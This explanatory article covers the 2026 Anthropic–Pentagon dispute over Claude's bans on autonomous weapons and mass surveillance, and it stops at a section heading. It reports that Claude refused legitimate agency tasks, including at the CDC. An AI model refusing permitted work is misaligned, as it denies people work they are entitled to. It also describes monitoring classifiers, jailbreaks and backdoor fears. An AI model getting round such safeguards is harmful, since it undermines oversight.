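# AI developers' safety restrictions and government contracts: the dispute over military use, and the charges of paternalism and censorship

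## What limits do AI developers put on the use of their models?

A large language model is a computer system that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents, write code or, when connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. A few companies build the most capable models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the GPT models and Google makes Gemini. All three sell to governments, businesses and private users. The same model can draft a newsletter or sort surveillance records, so the developers limit what customers may do with it. Most customers accept those limits without reading them, but armed forces do read them and some object.

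The main dispute is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, here called the Pentagon (government papers have called it the Department of War since September 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful uses" and kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and two federal courts, applying different statutes, disagreed about whether it could. Critics say the company was treating an elected government like a child, or taking decisions that belong to voters. Others object to safety restrictions in general and call them censorship. The strength of these complaints depends partly on whether a developer builds a restriction into the model, runs it in the surrounding software, or writes it into a contract.

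### Three layers of restriction

The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), identified three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that monitor the model in use, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy, the contract terms on what they may and may not do. Claude Gov, Anthropic's family of models for national security customers, has only some of this protection.

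Developers first set limits during training. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further to follow people's intentions and to decline some requests, which is called refusal. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic has disabled its model Claude from certain tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to conform to a written "constitution", which Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, described to the court as a set of principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

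Customers cannot inspect this layer, because training produces a vast table of numbers. The practical way to find out what a model will refuse is to ask it. The developer knows what behavior it was aiming for, though language models sometimes depart from it. Only the developer can alter a closed model such as Claude, and that takes more training. When the model refuses a request, the user goes without. If the user finds wording that gets past the refusal (a "jailbreak"), the training has failed on that occasion, but bypassing it is not in itself a legal breach, so any penalty has to come from one of the other layers.

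A developer can loosen trained limits for a particular customer only by using a separate model. Commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that Claude Gov handles such material and can analyse documents marked Top Secret. An agency that uses the commercial model is subject to its usual refusals, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was in 2025.

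The next layer is software that runs alongside the model. It includes classifiers, which score text for signs of harmful activity, and probes, which look for such signs in the model's internal workings. On the commercial product, these safeguards work in real time and can sometimes stop a response. The developer sees what they detect, while the user sees at most a blocked answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken a rule. The developer can also adjust this layer for individual customers. Anthropic has programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, on the theory that a vetted security researcher has good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger.

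Very little of this applies to Claude Gov. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block a response or otherwise affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. In its appeal, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states more broadly that once Claude is running in support of military operations, the company cannot operate or access any classifier, probe or other monitoring system. As a litigant, Anthropic has good reason to understate its powers, but the California court found the evidence on this point unrebutted.

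The remaining limit is the usage policy, which has a public version and which the developer can rewrite. In its March terms for customers on Google's Vertex cloud platform, Anthropic (2024) made the policy part of the contract, kept the right to update it, and required customers to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. Anthropic may warn customers who break the policy, and may also slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

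Each of those penalties depends on the company being able to notice a violation and cut off access. On Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot directly see how the model is used, and it cannot cut off access or otherwise enforce its policy by technical means. The California court called the version of the policy that covers the Pentagon's work "a purely contractual limit." If an analyst fed Claude Gov the phone records of a million Americans, Anthropic would probably find out from a journalist, a whistleblower or a contractor.

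A developer that believes the government has broken the terms of their contract may still have to keep working under it. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article on how the Pentagon buys AI, Trope points out that contracts under the standard defence purchasing rules must contain a disputes clause, which obliges the contractor to keep performing until the dispute is resolved. Commercial contracts seldom have a similar clause.

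Written usage restrictions still have some value. Government lawyers read contracts, and officials who would never notice a missing classifier may hesitate to order something their own agency has promised not to do. The Pentagon evidently thought the restrictions mattered, since it went to some trouble to have them removed. But restrictions of this kind depend on the customer's good faith. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, criticized this reliance when it announced its own Pentagon agreement in 2026, saying that other labs had cut back their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. That is a fair description of the monitoring of Claude Gov, but it omits the restraints trained into the model, which remain wherever the model is deployed.

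### How a model reaches a government user

Government users rarely connect to a developer's own website. Some reach its models through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing on its own machines. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that two Claude 3 models were available in AWS GovCloud, the section of Amazon's cloud for government work, and in a separate Amazon marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. Others use a prime contractor, a firm that holds the main contract with an agency and brings in other firms' products to fulfil it. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude through Palantir, a data analysis company, since November 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, also through partners' platforms.

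Anthropic has also obtained security approvals from the government. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, cleared Claude for the highest levels of cloud security that apply to unclassified and controlled information. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency separately spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

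Anthropic's involvement ends when it hands over the model. A deployed copy does not learn from its users or drift over time, because using it does not change the table of numbers that training produced. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model and have it completely replace the old one, since it cannot patch a model as a software company might patch a word processor.

Cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluate each new model before they approve it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests, but it does not conduct or supervise these evaluations.

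A developer influences a government deployment almost entirely before delivery. The US District Court for the Northern District of California emphasised that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The D.C. Circuit emphasised the restrictions the company builds in beforehand, and observed that these have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Both descriptions are accurate. Because the delivered model is fixed, its developer cannot interfere with it later, but any refusals the developer built in also remain until a new version arrives.

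### Buying software on the seller's terms

Federal agencies buy most everyday software as a commercial product. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has long directed them to accept the licence the seller customarily offers to the public, as long as it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. A seller's standard terms can therefore bind an agency once they are part of its contract, unless they conflict with federal law. The usual example of a conflicting term is a promise by the agency to cover the seller's losses without limit, because an agency may not commit money that Congress has not provided. An agency that dislikes a lawful term can negotiate or buy from someone else. The government may also end a contract "for convenience" if it judges that doing so is in its own interest, even if the seller has not breached the contract.

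When an agency gets a model through a prime contractor, it may never sign the developer's terms. The partners whose platforms carried Claude Gov agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. When a senior Pentagon official set out the case against Anthropic in March 2026, he referred to the terms of the company's contract with "our Prime contractor". In such cases, what a usage restriction obliges the government to do depends on what the contractor wrote into its own contract with the agency.

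The Pentagon takes a different approach to systems that companies build to its order. It bargains for the legal rights to operate and maintain them, because aircraft and vehicles stay in service for decades and it has learned to dislike depending on the original manufacturer for every repair. Trope describes an August 2025 guide in which the Pentagon extended this approach to AI, aiming to secure the rights to maintain and upgrade AI systems over their whole life. The approach fits closed language models badly, because an upgrade is a new model, which the Pentagon would have to get from the company whose terms it may not like.

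### Military limits, 2018 to 2026

Limits on military use began with a protest by Google employees. Google was using machine learning to label cars, buildings and people in drone footage for a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". The *New York Times* published the letter in April 2018, though Trope dates it to 2019. Google did not cancel the project, and the contract probably gave it no right to, but it declined to seek follow-on work. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Google was not developing AI for use in weapons but would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas. Over the next three years it won contracts to detect corrosion on Navy ships, support Air Force maintenance and supply part of a large CIA cloud.

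In June 2018 Google also published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The principles were a pledge about what Google itself would build, which it could withdraw without asking anyone, whereas a usage policy tells customers what they may do.

OpenAI's usage policy for a time banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI removed the ban when it rewrote the policy on 10 January 2024. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the rewrite as an effort to be clearer and give more specific guidance, and doesn't mention the military. The news aggregator Sumability, in *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, reported that the company wanted room to discuss cybersecurity tools for protecting critical infrastructure. It also reported that OpenAI had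 dropped its ban on weapons development. This seems to be wrong, since the rewritten policy still told users not to develop or use weapons, and the current one also forbids it.

Anthropic instead kept its general prohibitions and made exceptions by contract. Its *Usage Policy* effective 6 June 2024 already allowed the company to tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority. The first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons stayed in place.

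Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page that was online in December 2025, lists what the company considered when deciding on exceptions. The factors were whether the model suited the task, the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency was under. Anthropic therefore took some account of democratic authority, which critics say it ignores, but it decided for itself whether the oversight was sufficient.

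The same page gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception and says that all other restrictions remain. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. They had never permitted mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Someone who read only the help page would therefore have thought Anthropic's military work was somewhat more restricted than it was under the contracts.

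On 4 February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. The new text referred in general terms to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but listed no military use that Google would refuse to support.

The other two companies issued new policies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October, mostly clarified existing rules. The new text, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 November. It prohibits developing weapons and software for targeting or fire control, and identifying content to censor on a government's behalf. It also prohibits tracking people without their consent, and lists "battlefield management" as an example. An army that strictly followed the public text could use Claude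 for little beyond paperwork. However, the policy still lets Anthropic agree to looser terms in tailored government contracts when it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November 2026, bans the use of its models to develop, procure or use weapons. It also bars any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. The company may grant exceptions to a named partner for a named use. Approved customers must still preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance.

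## How did Anthropic and the Pentagon come to break over two prohibited uses?

The two prohibited uses caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a D.C. Circuit order published by The Volokh Conspiracy in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Both prohibitions were already in force when Anthropic received its Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Anthropic has said in court that Pentagon officials called Claude "far and away the best" model, a claim that helps its case.

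The fullest account of what went wrong is Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She had the two sides' emails and a long list of undisputed facts. A month later, the D.C. Circuit issued a ruling that described some of the same events in terms more favourable to the Pentagon.

### The talks over GenAI.mil

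In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which would cover the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but not the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

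Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated from early December. They traded arguments and draft contract language by email until 4 March. Lin found the private exchanges respectful throughout.

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In such a use, as the D.C. Circuit described it, the model would pick out a military target by itself, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the weapon. A supplier of brakes or parachutes might raise an objection similar to Amodei's. His objection was to the product as it stood, so it would weaken as the models improved.

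Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But his main argument was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to obey the law no longer protects people as it once did. Making Claude more reliable would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

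In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, and that it was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. This was a fair description of the limit on autonomous weapons, but only partly fair for the one on surveillance. Anthropic later told the court that giving up the limits would also contradict its founding values. Michael therefore had some reason to think Anthropic was giving him more than technical advice.

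The Pentagon had turned its negotiating position into a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy issued on 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. In one heading, he declared "Utopian Idealism" out and "Hard-Nosed Realism" in. After that, Michael could not easily exempt one supplier without explaining to the others why they were not exempt too. In one of his emails, he asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

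Meanwhile, both sides were talking in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Newspapers reported on the negotiations, citing unnamed sources, and quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

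### The deadline

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or that anyone had compromised it.

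He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats make more sense as bargaining than as the result of one risk assessment, which could hardly find Claude both too dangerous for the Pentagon to keep and too important for it to lose.

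Amodei refused the Pentagon's request in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose its own suppliers. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" agree, because in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values and in others it could not do the job well enough.

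President Trump posted his response at 3:47 the next afternoon, a little more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights and make it obey terms of service instead of the Constitution. He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during that period.

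About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and betrayal, and of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions. He said those decisions belonged to the commander in chief and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". This was one of the most heated versions of the democratic authority objection. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic, however, had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Taken literally, the order would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to run its payroll. Officials later narrowed it to work on defence contracts, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

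### The designation and the removal order

Civilian agencies acted on the president's post the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Officials completed the paperwork required by the exclusion laws afterwards. Michael finished a memorandum on the risk on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, four days after he had announced the outcome and called it final.

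The two designations used different laws: Section 3252, an exclusion law that refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Section 4713, a broader law that refers to "any person". The notices Anthropic received on 4 March contained no factual basis for the finding. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon handed over Michael's memorandum and the other supporting papers only on 19 March, ten days after the company went to court.

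The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says the Pentagon ordered its own units to remove Claude on 5 March, while Anthropic's brief gives the date as 6 March. The later date is almost certainly right. CBS News, in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, reported on a copy of the order dated 6 March and signed by Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Reuters reported the same date in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

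Davies gave the Pentagon's units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. She allowed for exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical national security work with no workable alternative, if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk. She issued a second version on 2 April. According to Breaking Defense, it was almost identical to the first, but it restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, and no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week earlier, Lin had temporarily blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders and the Section 3252 designation. The Pentagon has not said whether that ruling is why the phrase was dropped.

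### Michael's memorandum and Anthropic's answers

The only analysis behind the designation is Michael's four-page memorandum. He wrote that the risk began as a manageable business matter, grew during the negotiations when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and ended as "an unacceptable national security threat". Each increase followed something Anthropic's people had said or asked for, and nobody at the Pentagon had found anything new in the software.

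#### Control of the model

Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could interfere with a working system. He wrote that the company might disable Claude, or change its behaviour during an operation, if it believed the military had crossed one of Anthropic's red lines. He also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party, perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

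Anthropic answered that it cannot access or change a model after delivery. Michael had not identified a technical way for the company to do what he feared. By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped defending this part of his case. They conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The government still argued, more narrowly, that Anthropic could train its own moral judgments into a future version of Claude without telling the Pentagon. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly and done the damage later rather than pick a public fight over the wording. That is a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it does not address the more ordinary possibility that the next Claude declines some military task simply because of how Anthropic trained it.

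Something similar had already happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the D.C. Circuit gave weight to such refusals. Lin gave them less weight because the problem arose with the commercial model, Anthropic had worked with its partners to fix it, and nothing suggested malice or even carelessness. She had the stronger argument on whether the refusals showed hostility, but for a commander, an unintended refusal may be about as serious as a deliberate one.

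The problem with the narrower argument is that signing would not have removed the alleged risk. The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as an admission that the company could not have escaped the designation by accepting the clause on 27 February, although Hegseth's ultimatum had implied that it could.

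#### The "approval role"

According to Michael, Anthropic had demanded an approval role in the "operational decision chain". He later explained in a court declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines.

Anthropic denies that it ever asked for an approval role, and Lin found no evidence that it sought any say in operations beyond its usage restrictions. The two sides may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic saw an exception as a concession because it made a ban less rigid, but an officer with minutes to act would have had to telephone a supplier for permission. A ban with exceptions on request does involve the company more in particular operations than a flat ban would, and if Michael's account is accurate,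 Anthropic offered the Pentagon an arrangement that was bound to alarm it. Still, the calls would have concerned only the two prohibited uses, which is a narrower role than the place in the chain of command that Michael's wording suggests.

#### Conduct in the press

Michael complained that Anthropic had used good-faith negotiations for its own public relations and had grown "increasingly hostile" through the press. Anthropic says it was defending itself against public attacks from the department. The government had been hostile too. By the time Michael finished his memorandum, the president had called the company's staff "nut jobs", and Michael himself had publicly accused Amodei of having a "God complex", as Lazarus (2026) reported in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*.

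It is also unclear how an interview bears on the safety of software. The government answered that the issue was trust, since a company that behaved this way might do worse with its model. Lin replied that the record doesn't mention distrust or a supply chain risk until after the disagreement became public. The memorandum's discussion of the interview hurt the Pentagon most in her court, where it counted as evidence that officials were punishing the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit concluded instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

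#### The question about Venezuela

Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the company had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor through which the Pentagon used Claude. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

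Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Before the president's post, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. In Michael's later account, the whole incident consisted of a remark by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Lin pointed out that nobody had established what the executive was asking about. The question might have been moral or legal, or it might have been about whether Claude could do the task. Michael also did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

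The D.C. Circuit described the same episode as a dispute over whether the contract's prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. That description seems stronger than the evidence supports, since Michael himself wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" the use, and Anthropic agreed. Still, the Pentagon understandably disliked the question. A supplier that asks about one raid may object to the next, and military planners want to know about any objection before an operation begins.

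### Dealings after the break

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as a hostile party. The company received the notices of its designation later on 4 March.

The government's lawyers argued that the email supported their case, because the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after reading Anthropic's public statements if it had wanted to punish the company for them. Lin thought the record showed one set of officials working towards a deal while another made a public example of the company. She thought the government would probably have signed quietly once the punishment was over. The Pentagon may also simply have been badly coordinated. Under any of these explanations,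 the email is hard to reconcile with a real belief that Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces.

That same day, the news site The Information published a memorandum that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February, just after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. He dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about them was lies. He also wrote that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. Within two days he had apologised, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*. The government's lawyers have since cited the memorandum as a reason for distrust. It cannot have been one of Hegseth's reasons, because it became public the day after he signed. But it does show that Amodei had a much lower opinion of his negotiating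 partners than his courteous emails suggested.

The Pentagon also went on using Claude. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products then used in US operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic argues that nobody who feared sabotage would keep using the saboteur's software in a war. That argument goes a little too far, since a military cannot replace a system it depends on overnight, and a slow withdrawal may be safer than a sudden one. The continued use is stronger evidence against the Pentagon's claim that the matter was too urgent to hear Anthropic's side first.

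In April the government and Anthropic began working together on a separate matter, defensive cybersecurity. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use its new model, Mythos, for that purpose. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. It later gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help in securing critical software. Amodei discussed further cooperation with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports from around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies that wanted to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were already deploying it.

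Lin's order of 26 March had temporarily lifted the president's ban, so the agencies could use Mythos but did not have to. The government did not explain to her why it would want such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk. One likely reason is that finding flaws in software involves neither of the prohibited uses, so the two sides had nothing to dispute. If so, the government objected to Anthropic's terms but was willing to trust the company's models where those terms did not restrict what it wanted to do.

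Claude's removal from military systems continued regardless. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every Anthropic product in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September.

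## What would an "any lawful use" clause allow?

The effect of the clause Anthropic refused depends on what the law already forbids. Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, and that no further restriction was necessary. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* objects that this depends on what counts as surveillance. Michael's argument does not apply to lethal autonomous warfare, because American policy allows autonomous weapons.

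### The rules on surveillance of Americans

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. Since the 1970s, courts have mostly held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for location records from mobile phone towers. The Court widened the exception in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had obtained from Google the location histories of phones near a robbed credit union, and the Court held that this was a search even though the records covered only a short time. It repeated its earlier view that bank records and telephone numbers are different because they reveal less.

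The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 governs spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. An agency normally needs an order from a special court to tap an American's phone there. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to let agencies target foreigners abroad without individual orders, and agencies also pick up messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The Act regulates wiretaps and demands for records, but it does not cover an agency's purchase of a database.

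Executive Order 12333, issued by President Reagan in 1981, covers most other intelligence work. It lets the Pentagon collect foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but requires it to handle information about Americans under procedures approved by the attorney general, which are in the Pentagon's Manual 5240.01. A unit may collect an American's information only if it reasonably believes it needs the information for an authorised intelligence task, and never solely to monitor speech or other activity the Constitution protects. However, the manual treats data that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it much easier to collect.

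An officer who compiled files on American protesters because a general disliked them would break these rules, so Michael was right to that extent. The rules' weak point is the word "foreign". During the Vietnam War, an Army programme with some 1,500 agents kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Just Security cites it as a case of the military using foreign intelligence as cover for domestic politics, and argues that the present administration is again stretching what counts as foreign, by designating foreign groups as terrorists and then investigating Americans with slight connections to them.

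### Data bought from brokers

Data brokers gather records from phone apps and advertising markets and sell them. The Pentagon buys from them, Bang and Gallagher reported for Bloomberg in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*. Journalists found that Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Agencies argue that they need a warrant only when they compel a company to hand over data, and the Pentagon does not count its purchases as mass domestic surveillance.

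It is unclear how much the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), said it "seems unlikely" that the department sought to use Anthropic for this purpose, given the restrictions in US law. But EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a *New York Times* report that the government specifically asked Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. If the report is right, both sides could sincerely say they opposed mass surveillance while disagreeing about whether analyzing this data counts as mass surveillance.

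Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit is looking in an American city for supporters of a foreign terrorist group. It buys phone locations labelled with advertising IDs instead of names, records of the websites that devices visited, and card payments without the cardholders' names. The unit loads all three datasets into a language model and asks for profiles of likely sympathisers.

Buying the files breaks no settled rule. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the clear holding of *Chatrie* covers only data that the government compels a company to produce, and the Court did not decide what kind of consent would let a company sell location data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the decision should still end the government's argument, because it makes little sense for people to lose a privacy right when someone pays for their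 data. They may well be right about where the law is heading, but the Supreme Court has not ruled that way, and the rules for foreign intelligence may differ from those for police. The payment records have even less protection. A 1978 statute restricts what banks may give federal agencies, but it does not bind a broker who obtained similar data elsewhere.

Once the unit has the files, a 2024 government framework on purchased data applies. The unit's agency must decide whether the files are "sensitive". That depends on whether they hold a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information or reveal enough about people's activities to show a pattern of life. Location data does not automatically count as sensitive. If the agency decides the files are sensitive, it also chooses the safeguards, such as limiting access or deleting Americans' details.

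The model then combines the files. A phone that is at one house every night and at one dental surgery every weekday probably belongs to someone who lives in that house and works at that surgery. If a card is used to buy petrol whenever that phone is at a filling station, the card and phone probably have the same owner, and property records may show that person's name. No federal statute specifically forbids an intelligence agency from combining records it lawfully holds. A lawyer could argue that combining them is itself a search, because together they reveal much more about a person's life than any single file would, but the Supreme Court has not applied that reasoning to purchased data.

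The profiles are subject to more legal limits. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions for records that a statute authorises or that fall within authorised law enforcement. The Pentagon's manual also bans collecting information solely to monitor protected activity. The unit would have broken that rule if it had asked the model who was likely to attend a protest and had no other reason for asking, but it began with a foreign terrorist group, so it probably has not broken any rule. Officers would still generally need a warrant to search one of these people's houses, but they would already have a list of houses to search.

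Whether the exercise is lawful therefore depends on its stated purpose, and hardly at all on how many Americans are in the files. Anthropic's prohibition would presumably have applied when the model began joining records on a whole city, whatever the purpose.

### Has the law fallen behind AI?

Amodei replied to the Pentagon that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI, as quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). Buying and combining data long predate language models, and intelligence agencies were already using software such as Palantir's Gotham to reconstruct people's routines. But the older tools mostly linked records that shared a name or telephone number, after analysts had sorted the material into categories. A language model can read unsorted posts and transcripts and infer who wrote them and what the writers believe. In studies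 that Just Security describes, models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews that researchers had anonymized.

Until recently, the shortage of analysts protected people as much as the law did. A rule that lets officials search any data they can buy does limited harm when they have time to examine only a little of it. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Carpenter*, where it gave weight to the fact that phone records let police retrace anyone's past movements in a way that was unknown before the digital age.

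*Chatrie* also shows how slowly courts act. Google received its first warrant for the phones near a crime scene in 2016, 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The robbery in the case took place in 2019, and the Court held seven years later that the practice was a search. A product decision had stopped the practice at Google a year before the ruling, when the company moved location histories onto users' own phones and said that it could no longer answer such warrants.

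The government can reasonably reply that Congress knows about the purchases and may have decided to leave the practice alone. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban many of the purchases, and the Senate did not take it up. A company that dislikes that result is in the same position as anyone else whose bill failed. This history weakens Amodei's claim that the law has merely not caught up. It also contradicts Michael's claim that the law already forbids the practice, since Congress would hardly need to ban something already illegal.

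### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

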